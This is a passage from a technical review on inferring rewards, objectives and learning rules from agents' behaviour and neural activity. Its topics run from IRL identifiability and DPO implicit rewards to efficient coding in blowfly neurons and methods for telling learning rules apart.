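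Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour favours the wrong explanations, where simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that already describes the policy needs only a few more instructions to describe a person with no preferences. A realistic account has to include the size of each of the person's biases, which takes far more instructions. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is bad at getting it, adds little more than two minus signs to the program. The argument depends on the programming language, because the right explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict it to languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

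Observing the agent in more environments does not solve this problem, since an agent that wants to avoid C but chooses the actions that serve that goal worst will head for C in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

Their proof concerns an observer who sees only the policy, so internal activity might rule out some of the alternatives. A recording that showed an agent working out the consequences of each move before choosing would be evidence against pure habit. It would be less useful for testing the reversed explanation. Suppose a network assigns −1 to moving to C and −0.81 to moving to A, then picks the lower number. We could describe the agent as minimising costs or as perversely minimising rewards, but the mechanism would be the same.

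An observer with a nearly correct model of the agent can still infer a badly wrong reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount, or in where actions are assumed to lead, removes any guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5, a distance they consider very large.

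The corridor shows why. Raising the potential at B to 50 makes the shaped rewards 45, −49 and −50. With a discount of 0.9, an agent goes to C under either the original or the shaped reward. With a discount of 0.89, the original reward still favours going to C, but the shaped reward favours pacing forever, which returns about −47.9 from B, whereas finishing returns −49. If the true discount is 0.9 and an observer assumes 0.89, the observer sees both agents go to C and draws the same conclusion about their rewards. But the two rewards favour opposite behaviour at the assumed discount, so that conclusion must be wrong about at least one of the agents.

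These are worst cases, and this one needed a potential 50 times the size of the real reward. An observer with good reason to believe that rewards are small, or that few moves earn any, could rule it out. Some errors are also harmless. Assuming the wrong β for a softmax agent only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. But nobody knows the right discount for a living animal, and the standard models may assume the wrong kind of discounting. Skalse and Abate note that people and many other animals seem to discount hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate changes with the delay. The three most common models in inverse reinforcement learning all assume a fixed rate. Methods that infer what neurons optimise, the subject of the next section, also have to assume how the system pursues its objective.

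### Adding the value function

If the observer does know how the agent plans, the value function can distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. Shaping by Φ lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s). The value of B, for example, is 1 under the original reward and −4 under the shaped one. Someone who could read the value of B from inside the agent would know which of the two rewards was right.

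Cao and colleagues give the general form. For an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by λ,

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, V is its value function, including future bonuses, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the state that the action leads to. In the corridor with the original reward and λ = 0.1, the agent moves from B to C 85.5% of the time, and the values are 0.914 at A, 1.016 at B and 0 at C. The formula then recovers both rewards at B:

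B to C: 0.1 × log 0.855 + 1.016 − 0 = 1.00

B to A: 0.1 × log 0.145 + 1.016 − 0.9 × 0.914 = 0.00

Counting the unknowns shows why the value function is exactly enough to determine the reward when the policy is known. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300 of them, three independent probabilities per state, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The values of the 100 states supply the other 100.

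For an agent that never makes mistakes, the value function determines the reward only for the moves the agent takes and sets an upper limit on the reward for the others. For example, given the value function for the original reward, the reward for moving from B to A could be anything up to V(B) − 0.9 × V(A) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For any choice of V, the formula produces a reward under which the observed policy is optimal and V is the value function. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the agent whose activity is 0.9 at A and −4 at B. The unit could be the value function under the shaped reward, or it could register how brightly lit the squares are. The policy fits either interpretation, so the researcher needs some other reason to believe that the unit represents value.

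### Finding a value function inside an agent

A trained network may not contain a value function. At B, the agent can choose between C and A using only the margin of 0.19, which is the same under both rewards. A network could compute such margins directly without representing 1 or −4. Some training methods use a component that estimates value, but the developer can discard it after training because the policy can run without it.

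In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) note that for an ideal softmax agent, the logarithm of each action's probability is proportional to Q(s, a) − V(s), so a good policy may implicitly encode something about value. They present this as a reason to expect value information in a capable model, not as proof of it. But the equation depends only on the difference between Q and V. Reward shaping lowers both by the same amount, so that difference cannot identify the reward.

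Even if a model's activity contains information about its reward, a researcher usually has to know the reward to find it. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of language models as they answered questions such as mathematics problems. They trained it to make each estimate agree with the estimate one token later, and the last estimate agree with the result, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe worked almost as well when they limited its input to less than 1% of the units in a layer, which they named value neurons. But because they had supplied the reward themselves, they could use the probe to show that a model's activity helped to predict correct answers, but not to discover that training had rewarded correctness.

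Suppose the internal activity of an agent in the corridor only distinguishes A from B. A probe trained to predict the original reward will output 1 at B, and one trained to predict the shaped reward will output −4. Both will be perfectly accurate, so their accuracy provides no evidence about which reward the agent received.

Interventions provide stronger evidence that a model uses the information. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Averaged over the four early layers they tried, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing randomly chosen units left it at 74.6%. They also tested factual recall in one of these layers, and it changed little. They caution that the units might matter because their activity is unusually large, and that retraining the probe might identify different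 units. A model could also need to estimate whether its reasoning is on track without having correct answers as its goal.

Recording the agent while it learns does not automatically solve the problem either. Many agents learn values from a prediction error,

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which compares the reward r plus the discounted value of the new state with the value of the old one. Imagine an optimistic agent that receives the original reward but starts with a value of 5 for B and 0 elsewhere. Its first move from A to B produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. An agent that receives the shaped reward and starts with values of zero has an error of 4.5 + 0 − 0 = 4.5. If they have the same experiences and learn at the same rate, their errors stay equal for ever, because their values always differ by exactly the potential. A recording of prediction errors therefore cannot separate the reward from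 the agent's initial expectations. A recording of the values could, if the researcher knew where to find them and on what scale to read them.

### Reading a reward from a fine-tuned language model

In one important case, researchers can calculate differences in reward without finding a value function. When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two models. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x and a response y, the best possible policy is

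π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 each, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios of fine-tuned to reference probability are 1.6 and 0.4, and their logarithms, 0.470 and −0.916, differ by 1.386. The reward for the favoured response was therefore higher by 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139.

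The formula treats a whole response as one action with nothing after it, so it has no term corresponding to the value of B. A constant for each prompt remains unknown. Adding 10 to the reward for every response to one prompt would not change the best policy, so we cannot tell from the formula whether training rewarded answers about cooking more generously than answers about law. This ambiguity does not affect predictions of which response the model will favour.

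The formula requires β and the probabilities that both models give to each response. Someone with access to both sets of weights can calculate these probabilities without examining the models' internal activity. Without β, the formula gives only the relative sizes of the reward differences. It also assumes that training reached the optimum and, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, that the model is flexible enough to represent the best policy. If the developers in the example had stopped training when the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.35, the formula would have given a difference of 0.062, less than half the true figure.

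The formula also gives a value when training used no reward. If the developers had instead trained the model to imitate texts in which the favoured response appeared 80% of the time, the probabilities would again have moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The formula with β = 0.1 would again have given 0.139. A researcher can interpret that number as a reward only if they already know that training maximised a reward with this penalty. Even then, it describes what training rewarded only on the prompts it used. On prompts unlike those, the same calculation measures how far fine-tuning changed the model's responses, whether or not any reward favoured the change.

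## Inferring an objective by assuming that neurons are optimal

To infer an objective from neural activity, researchers need an assumption that connects the two, usually that evolution and learning have made the neurons about as good as they can be at something. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, calls this a hard inverse problem, because researchers want to know which selection pressures shaped a system but can observe only its present state. Researchers using the normative method work forwards. They propose an objective and some constraints, calculate which neural properties would serve the objective best, and compare those properties with recordings. A close match counts as evidence for the objective.

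### Efficient coding in the fly's eye

The best-known example is efficient coding, which Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed about seventy years ago. According to this hypothesis, sensory neurons transmit as much information about the world as their limits allow. The information that a response y carries about a stimulus x is

I(x, y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

where H(x) is the uncertainty about the stimulus beforehand, in bits, and H(x|y) is the uncertainty that remains once the response is known.

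Suppose a neuron has four response levels and no noise. If natural stimuli produce each level a quarter of the time, the response carries 2 bits. If they produce one level 70% of the time and the others 10% each, it carries only 1.36 bits. The response carries the most information when all levels are used equally often, so the response curve should be steep where stimuli are common and flat where they are rare. More exactly, the neuron's response to a stimulus, as a fraction of its maximum, should equal the fraction of natural stimuli that are weaker.

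Simon Laughlin tested this prediction in 1981 on the blowfly's large monopolar cells, which respond to changes in brightness. He measured how often each level of contrast occurs in natural scenes and predicted the whole curve from those measurements alone. He then recorded the cells' responses to sudden increases and decreases in contrast, and the measured curve closely resembled the predicted one. Many neuroscientists consider this the first experimental confirmation of efficient coding.

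The match is impressive because Laughlin had no free parameters. But he compared the cells with the best code for only one objective, and a different objective might have predicted a similar curve.

### How the assumed loss changes the best code

*Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) makes the choice of objective explicit. Its theory has four parts: how often each stimulus occurs (the prior), how the neuron turns stimuli into responses, a limit on the neuron's resources, and a loss that scores the uncertainty left after each response. Classic efficient coding is the special case in which the loss is entropy.

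They illustrate the difference with three ways of encoding a stimulus that varies in two directions. The columns on the right give scores for the remaining uncertainty, which is measured as a standard deviation in each direction. Lower scores are better.

| Uncertainty left in the two directions | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
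| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Entropy depends on the product, so the first code transmits the most information, even though it transmits nothing about the second direction. An animal that needed to avoid large errors in either direction would do better with the third code.

For Laughlin's cells, Park and Pillow used a family of losses in which the loss is the size of the error in estimating the contrast, raised to a power p. With p = 2, an error of 4 gives sixteen times the loss of an error of 1, but with p = ½ it gives only twice the loss. As p approaches zero, the best code becomes the one that maximises information.

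A standard result shows how p affects the curve. If a noiseless neuron has many response levels, and P(x) is how common stimulus x is, then the best curve has

slope at x proportional to P(x)^(1/(1+p))

If one contrast is eight times as common as another, the curve that maximises information is eight times as steep at the common contrast as at the rare one. The optimal curve is four times as steep there for p = ½ and twice as steep for p = 2. A higher p gives more of the response range to rare stimuli, where a coarse code would make large errors.

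Park and Pillow took ten response measurements from Laughlin's published figure and compared them with the best curve for each loss. The typical gap was 0.051 for maximising information and 0.015 for minimising the square root of the error (p = ½), on a scale where the full response is 1. They conclude that the second objective explains the cells better. The measured curve also implies that the cell gives middling responses more often than extreme ones, as expected if the size of errors matters, whereas maximising information would make all responses equally common.

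This is good evidence against pure information maximisation, given the other assumptions, but weaker evidence for an exponent of exactly ½. Park and Pillow tried exponents from ½ to 4 in steps of ½, so the best value could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They also note that the result would have been different if they had measured errors on a scale other than contrast. They cite some independent support from Schaffner and colleagues, who worked out which code would earn an animal the most reward over many choices between two options and arrived at the same curve as p = ½.

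### Different explanations of the same curve

The slope formula also shows how assuming the wrong prior can lead to inferring the wrong objective. Suppose a cell's curve is four times as steep at one contrast as at another. The cell could be maximising information if the first contrast is four times as common, minimising the square root of the error if it is eight times as common, or minimising the squared error if it is 64 times as common. Laughlin's measurements of natural scenes make it possible to choose between these explanations.

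Park and Pillow ran into this problem with H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. When they assumed that the neuron was adapted to the Gaussian distribution of motion used in the experiment, the best-fitting exponent was 5.75. But flying blowflies sometimes turn abruptly, so large motions are probably more common in nature than a Gaussian distribution implies. With a prior that gave large motions more probability, the curve fitted better and the exponent rose to 8.5. The two explanations predicted almost the same distribution of spike counts, with probabilities that differed by at most 0.008. Park and Pillow therefore treat the exponents as descriptions of this recording, not as estimates of what the neuron minimises. They add that several combinations of loss and constraint may make the same code optimal.

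Neurons with the same objective can also behave differently. Młynarski reviews attempts to explain why the retina's output cells are so diverse. The cells may have different objectives, such as detecting prey or signalling a change of scene, or they may share an objective but receive different inputs. A recording of thousands of these cells found that their sensitivity to surrounding light varied smoothly from the top of the visual field to the bottom. This matches what a single objective predicts if the light, and therefore the amount of noise, varies in the same way. Cells can specialise even when both their objective and their inputs are the same, because a population optimised as a whole benefits from a division of labour.

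A prediction about single cells is useful only if the objective determines what each cell should do. But rotating a network's activity can often scramble the responses of individual units without affecting its output. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study a family of models that limit energy use and allow no negative firing rates. They prove that if the cells' responses are different enough from one another, every optimal solution contains the same set of single-cell responses. A researcher can then reject an objective if the cells' responses don't match those in its optimal solutions. The theorem does not rule out other objectives that would produce the same responses.

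One way to reduce the number of candidate objectives is to require each one to explain more of the data. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a review, describes a possible search for the objectives, constraints and learning rules that would together produce every measured feature of a circuit, but acknowledges that this would be difficult. Matching every feature would be a much harder test to pass than matching one curve.

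### Treating each neuron as an agent

The normative method can test only objectives that somebody has thought of. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkačik and Marre (2021) instead calculate the objective from the activity, using inverse reinforcement learning. They treat each neuron as an agent with two actions, firing and staying silent. Its state consists of the activity of the other neurons and any external input. All the neurons share one reward, r, which depends on the current state of the network and its input. This reward describes which states are useful for whatever the network does, and need not be a signal in the brain.

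Each neuron also pays a coding cost for departing from its average firing rate. Suppose a neuron fires half the time overall, but 90% of the time in one particular state. Its cost in that state is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

A neuron has zero coding cost if its activity doesn't depend on anything around it. The network is optimal if it maximises its average reward minus λ times the total coding cost, where λ sets the weight of that cost. Like the occasional mistakes of a softmax agent, this cost lets us infer from the neurons' activity how much better firing is than staying silent.

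For a network with no external input, there is a formula for the reward. Write σ for the state of the whole network and σᵢ for the state of neuron i. Then

r(σ) = k × Σᵢ log [ p(σᵢ | the other neurons) / p(σᵢ) ] + C

The sum runs over all the neurons, C is a constant that doesn't affect the best activity, and k is a positive scale factor that depends on λ. Each term compares how likely a neuron's state is, given the states of the others, with how likely it is in general. A network state has a high reward if its neurons are in states that the others make likely.

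Suppose two neurons are both active 40% of the time, both silent 40% of the time, and in different states the other 20%. Each neuron is active 50% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the other is active. With k = 1, the reward when they agree is 2 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.94, and the reward when they differ is 2 × log(0.2/0.5) = −1.83. So the formula describes a network whose function is to keep the two neurons in the same state.

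The inferred reward is unique, up to scale and a constant, because the method assumes that reward depends only on the current state. This excludes potential shaping, in which the reward for a move also depends on where the move leads. But the formula would give the same rewards if the two neurons agreed just because of how they were wired together, with no benefit to the animal. It finds a reward for any pattern of activity that this kind of network can produce, so finding one is not evidence that the network is optimising anything.

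### Recovering a known reward from eight neurons

Chalk and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks whose reward they had chosen. The first network had eight neurons and received an input with two possible values. The reward was 1 if the network fired exactly two spikes for one input or exactly six for the other, and 0 otherwise. They optimised the network for this reward and then tried to recover the reward from the network's activity alone.

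There is no simple formula for the reward when the network has an external input, so they searched for the reward that made the observed activity most likely. The reward could take a different value for each of the 512 combinations of network state and input, but the estimates clustered around two values. The higher value belonged only to the states with two or six spikes for the appropriate input. This pattern would have been hard to guess from the spikes or from the response curves of individual neurons. The estimates became more accurate with more data.

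They then used the inferred reward to predict how the network would change in new conditions. In one test, they reduced how often one input value was present from half the time to a quarter. In another, they removed a neuron. The more data they used to infer the reward, the closer their predictions came to the activity of a network reoptimised for the new conditions. A summary of the original activity would not necessarily have predicted how the remaining seven neurons would compensate for the loss of the eighth. In a real brain, the correct reward is unknown, so predictions of this kind are the main way to check an inferred one.

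The method can also infer what information an animal needs, which efficient coding does not specify. Chalk and colleagues optimised seven neurons to transmit whether at least four pixels in a seven-pixel image were on. If a network encodes a feature efficiently, its reward should be proportional to the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the spikes would assign to the feature's true value. The inferred reward had this form, and it changed abruptly between three and four "on" pixels, although each neuron's response changed smoothly. The researchers could therefore identify the feature and check that the network encoded it efficiently.

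### What happens in larger networks

A population of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible states. Eight neurons have 256 states, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, far too many to observe. The data needed to estimate the reward also grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

For larger networks, Chalk and colleagues therefore approximate the value function with a simpler function, for example one that depends only on individual neurons and pairs of neurons. They tried this on twelve neurons in a ring, with a reward of 1 whenever only four neighbouring neurons were active. The optimised network produced a bump of activity that drifted around the ring, much like the activity in models of how rodents and flies track which way they are facing.

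This approximation makes the reward ambiguous again. Twelve neurons have 4,096 states, each of which could have its own reward, but the simplified value function has only 78 adjustable numbers (12 for single neurons and 66 for pairs). The researcher therefore has to assume something about the form of the reward. Chalk and colleagues compared three assumptions.

| Assumed form of the reward | Reasonable fit to the true reward? | Predicted activity under a higher coding cost? |
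|---|---|---|
| Only a few states have any reward | Yes | Yes |
| Reward depends on pairs of neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Reward depends only on the number of active neurons | Yes | No |

The third assumption probably did well because the fit was averaged over the states that the network visited. There are 495 ways to choose four active neurons out of twelve, but only 12 in which the four are neighbours. Because the optimised network concentrates on those 12, a reward for any four active neurons would look nearly right. The error became apparent only when doubling the coding cost changed the network's activity. A good fit in one condition is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, even when the network is optimal.

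Chalk and colleagues acknowledge that the method could give misleading results if a network is only approximately optimal. They also assume that the coding cost is the only constraint. Real neurons use energy to fire, and the method would include this energy use in the objective by assigning lower rewards to states with many spikes. The inferred reward might still predict activity well, but a researcher could mistake an energy limit for a goal of the circuit.

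### Testing whether a system is optimal

Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, treat optimality as a hypothesis that can be partly true. They start with a proposed utility U, a score for how well a neuron with properties θ would perform. Before looking at the data, they give each set of properties a probability

P(θ) proportional to exp(βU(θ))

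If β is zero, all properties are equally likely, however well they perform. As β grows, the probability concentrates on those that perform best. For example, if one response curve transmits 0.8 bits and another 0.3, the first is about seven times as likely when β = 4 and about 400 times as likely when β = 12.

The test is whether some positive β explains the recordings significantly better than zero does. This avoids asking whether a neuron is exactly at the optimum, which evolution may never have reached. It also accounts for uncertainty in the data. In a simulation with only 20 observations of each neuron, Młynarski and colleagues tested three neurons with low, medium and high utility, and only the high-utility neuron gave significant evidence of optimisation.

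The estimate of β also measures how strongly a population is optimised for the proposed task. In a simulated population of 64 neurons with a true β of 12, the estimate was 12.8. In another, the neurons were all similar to one another but did not perform the task especially well, and the estimate was zero, so similarity alone did not produce a high estimate.

Researchers can leave parts of the objective open. If neurons trade information against the number of spikes they fire, researchers can estimate both the exchange rate and β from the data. But they still have to propose that information and spikes are the quantities being traded. A high β shows that the neurons do unusually well by the proposed objective, but they may do as well by others. Laughlin's cells would probably appear strongly optimised both for maximum information and for p = ½, because the two predicted curves are so close.

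Młynarski and colleagues also use the proposed utility to help estimate a neuron's properties when data are scarce. In simulations, assuming that cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to only a few images gave better estimates of what each cell responds to. They expect that such an assumption could help even if it is not exactly right, as long as it captures some regularities in the data. Better estimates therefore do not prove that the cells have the assumed objective.

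### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

An animal can pursue its objective sensibly and still perform badly because it is wrong about the world. A method that assumes the animal's beliefs are correct will then infer the wrong reward. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) infer the reward and the beliefs together, assuming that the animal chooses the best actions according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world.

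The test case is a virtual-reality task that neuroscientists already use with animals. A "firefly" appears briefly on the ground, and the animal gets a reward if it steers to where the firefly was and stops close enough. It sees the ground moving past but no landmarks, so it has to estimate its position from its speed. An animal that keeps stopping short might be overestimating its speed, or it might judge the extra effort not worth the reward.

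Kwon and colleagues first trained a neural network to perform the task well under a wide range of beliefs and rewards, which they supplied as extra inputs. They then searched this range for the combination that made an observed agent's movements most likely. The researcher can't observe what the agent perceives, so the method averages over what the agent might have seen. With about 500 fireflies' worth of movements from a simulated agent, the estimates closely matched the true settings.

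The search covers only beliefs and rewards that the researchers included, and the simulated agent came from the same family of models. The experiment therefore shows that the method works if its assumptions are right. The method also uses only behaviour. *Inferring Inference* (Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses neural activity, but to find the procedure by which a brain combines evidence, not its reward. It recovers that procedure from a simulated brain, up to transformations that change the procedure's description without changing the activity it predicts. It assumes that the brain uses the same basic operation throughout.

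### Results from real recordings

None of these studies has recovered an unknown objective from the activity of a real brain and then confirmed it independently. Chalk and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues, and Vasudeva Raju and colleagues demonstrated their methods in simulations. Młynarski and colleagues applied theirs to three real datasets, including recordings from macaque visual cortex, but to test utilities they had proposed. Park and Pillow came closest in their analysis of Laughlin's cells, where they used real responses to choose among objectives. But they chose from a family with a single adjustable number, and took the prior, the constraint and the scale of measurement as given.

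*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse reinforcement learning to rats with electrodes in their brains. The rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then release it within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. The method infers a reward from when the rats released the lever, without using the neural activity. It then trains a neural network to predict that reward from the activity of about 30 neurons in each of two rats.

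The inferred reward reproduced the rats' release times exactly, but the method guarantees this for any behaviour. Predicting releases on new trials was a more demanding test. The method predicted the correct fifth-of-a-second interval 36% of the time for one rat and 44% for the other, compared with 21% and 34% for a network trained to predict the action directly. Kalweit and colleagues also report that silencing certain neurons in the model had effects similar to those of silencing them in living rats. These results are useful for predicting behaviour from neural activity, but they don't show that the neurons represent the inferred reward or that the rats were pursuing it.

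A stronger test would follow the simulations of Chalk and colleagues. Researchers would infer a reward from a living circuit, silence some of its cells or change its inputs, and check whether the remaining cells adapt as predicted. A failed prediction could mean either that the inferred reward was wrong or that the circuit had adapted only partly. Chalk and colleagues suggest checking whether the activity at least changes in a direction that improves the inferred objective. That would require recordings before, during and after the adaptation.

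## Telling learning rules apart in artificial networks

Recordings of a system as it learns may also reveal its learning rule. Researchers choose the rule in an artificial network, so they can check whether a method identifies it correctly. Nayebi and colleagues did this with 1,056 networks and four rules. Two of them, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, use backpropagation. Gradient descent with momentum carries part of each step into the next, and Adam scales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. The other two are feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections, and information alignment, which adjusts the feedback connections during training, partly by a Hebbian process, to preserve information between neighbouring layers.

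The networks learned four tasks. The first was to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 categories. The second, SimCLR, used the same photographs without labels and trained networks to respond similarly to altered versions of one picture. The third was to recognise spoken words against background noise, and the fourth was to sort small images from the CIFAR-10 set into ten categories. Each of the first three tasks used six deep network designs, and the fourth used four shallower ones, giving 22 combinations of task and design. Each combination was trained with four learning rules and 12 combinations of batch size and random seeds.

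Nayebi and colleagues saved each network 21 times, at the start and after every five passes through the training data. From each layer they took summary statistics, such as the mean and median, of three quantities: the weights, the activations, and the layer-wise activity change, which is how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from a single layer's statistics over the course of training, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

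The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It rarely mistook one rule for another and did about equally well with any of the three quantities. A linear classifier did worst with activations. The classifiers confused Adam with momentum descent more often than they confused the two alignment rules with each other. Adam and momentum descent use the same gradient but compute the step from it differently, so differences in the direction of updates seem easier to detect than differences in their size.

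The classifiers easily separated information alignment from momentum descent even in a family of designs where both reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in how well the networks had learned do not explain the result. Differences in training settings may have helped a little. Feedback alignment used Adam's scaling and a base learning rate of 0.001, while information alignment and momentum descent both used a rate of 0.125 in the same family. But Adam and momentum descent differed in the same settings and were the hardest pair to separate, so the settings are unlikely to explain much.

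### When to measure, and what

For a fixed number of snapshots, wider spacing worked better. Four snapshots taken 25 passes apart cover three quarters of training, while four taken five passes apart cover 15%. Classifiers trained on one third of the learning period also did worse when tested on another third. An experimenter who can make only a few recordings should therefore spread them over the whole course of learning.

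To imitate laboratory conditions, Nayebi and colleagues added noise and sampled only some of the units, down to about 3 in every 100,000. They tested one network design with the two alignment rules, so guessing would be right half the time. Activations held up best under both noise and sparse sampling. Weights identified the rule well when measured precisely, but poorly with even modest noise. They conclude that recordings from several hundred neurons could be enough to identify the rule, while noisy images of synapses might be useless.

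Activations may have done better partly because the researchers added noise of the same absolute size to all three quantities. Even the smallest amount of noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual weights in networks like these are usually much smaller than that.

### What a classifier cannot identify

Every network was trained with one of the four rules the classifier could choose from. The classifier would have assigned a network trained with any other rule to one of those four. Nayebi and colleagues left out purely Hebbian learning, for example, because it tends to fail in deep networks without something to stabilise it. A brain might use a rule that nobody has yet proposed.

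A classifier for brains would also have to be trained on simulations, since no one has brains labelled with their learning rules. It would then need to work on systems unlike those it was trained on. Encouragingly, the random forest lost little accuracy on designs that were not in its training data. It did worst when it was trained on networks that had learned supervised tasks and tested on SimCLR networks, and when it was trained on deep networks and tested on the shallow ones. In the second case, the task changed along with the design.

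Nayebi and colleagues varied the objective to make sure that the rule could be identified without knowing the objective, which they did not try to identify. The poor transfer to SimCLR suggests that the objective affects the course of learning, because ImageNet classification and SimCLR used the same photographs and the same network designs. But a classifier for objectives would have the same problem with objectives missing from its list of candidates, and some pairs of rule and objective produce identical records, as the earlier example with L₁ and L₂ showed.

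Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2021) did focus on the objective. According to *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, they simulated networks learning to make decisions and found that different objectives led to different speeds of learning.

### A cursor with a known decoder

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray) compares the change in activity with each rule's prediction, so it needs no labelled examples. It uses a brain–machine interface, in which a computer turns the activity of an animal's neurons into movements of a cursor. The experimenter writes the decoder, the formula for this conversion, and so knows exactly how far each neuron moves the cursor, while the animal has to learn this.

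Suppose two neurons have activities h₁ and h₂, the decoder puts the cursor at 2h₁ + h₂, and the cursor is too far to the left. The neurons can learn by trial and error, a form of reinforcement learning. Each neuron's activity jitters at random, and when a jitter coincides with a better result than usual, the synapses change to make that jitter more likely. A jitter in the first neuron moves the cursor twice as far as an equal jitter in the second, so on average the rule raises the first neuron's activity twice as much. This is the direction of the true gradient, even though nothing in the brain represents the decoder.

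A supervised rule uses the size and direction of the cursor's error, so it needs an internal estimate of how much each neuron affects the cursor. Suppose the experimenter has just changed the decoder from h₁ + 2h₂ to 2h₁ + h₂, and the brain's estimate still matches the old one. The rule then raises h₁ and h₂ in the ratio 1 : 2. Raising them by 1 and 2 moves the cursor 4 units to the right, while a change of the same size in the ratio 2 : 1 would move it 5.

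The experimenter can now compare the direction of the observed change in activity with the direction each rule predicts, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions match exactly. If the activities rise by 1.1 and 1.9, the cosine is 0.998 for the supervised rule and 0.84 for reinforcement learning, so the supervised rule is the better explanation.

Portes and colleagues tested this on simulated recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, as neurons in the motor cortex do. Each network had 50 units and learned to move a cursor to one of four targets. They then changed the decoder and retrained identical copies of the network with each rule. Activity in a recurrent network changes from moment to moment, so they compared how each state led to the next before and after learning. The method identified the right rule as long as the internal estimate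 differed enough from the new decoder. It also worked when they had to infer the internal estimate from activity recorded before the decoder changed, if the old and new decoders were not too similar.

The method can fail in several ways:

- If the internal estimate is nearly correct, both rules predict the same change. In a simulation where the estimate improved with practice, the rules were distinguishable early in learning but not late.
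- Strong feedback from the cursor's position can dominate the activity. Networks trained by reinforcement learning then gave the wrong answer.
- The jitter may be uneven. If its variance is four times as large in the second neuron, reinforcement learning raises the activities in the ratio 2 × 1 : 1 × 4, or 1 : 2, exactly as the supervised rule does.

In the simulations, uneven noise caused trouble mainly for networks trained with the supervised rule, when the noise was confined to very few patterns of activity.

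The test detects only whether learning follows the true gradient, so changes in the ratio 2:1 would fit reinforcement learning but also a supervised rule with an accurate internal estimate. The objective is again assumed, since both simulated rules reduce the squared distance between the cursor and its target, and the predictions depend on the animal trying to reduce that same quantity.

### Fitting a rule to the data

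Researchers can fit the coefficients of a general formula for synaptic change instead of choosing from a list of candidate rules. In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) let the change in a synapse depend on the activity x of the neuron before it, the activity y of the neuron after it, and its present weight w. Their formula adds up all 27 products of x, y and w with powers from 0 to 2, each multiplied by its own coefficient. They simulate a network with initial coefficients, then adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until the network's activity matches the recording.

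They tested this on simulated data from Oja's rule, a well-known version of Hebbian learning:

Δw = xy − y²w

The first term is Hebbian, and the second stops synapses from growing without limit. With x = 1 and y = 2, for example, a weight of 0.3 grows by 0.8, while a weight of 0.5 does not change. The fit recovered the rule, with coefficients close to 1 and −1 for these two terms and close to 0 for the other 25. It remained accurate when only half the neurons were recorded, but did poorly when the recording was both sparse and very noisy. The fitted network also had the same architecture as the one that produced the data, which a researcher studying a mammal's brain could not guarantee.

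Fitting learning rules to behaviour was less reliable. Mehta and colleagues simulated animals that accepted or rejected a stimulus and sometimes received a reward, then fitted rules to the choices alone. In the table, r is the reward minus the average of recent rewards. A perfect match would score 1 for both weights and activity.

| True rule for Δw | Match to weights | Match to activity | Behaviour explained |
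|---|---|---|---|
| xr | 0.78 | 0.94 | 62% |
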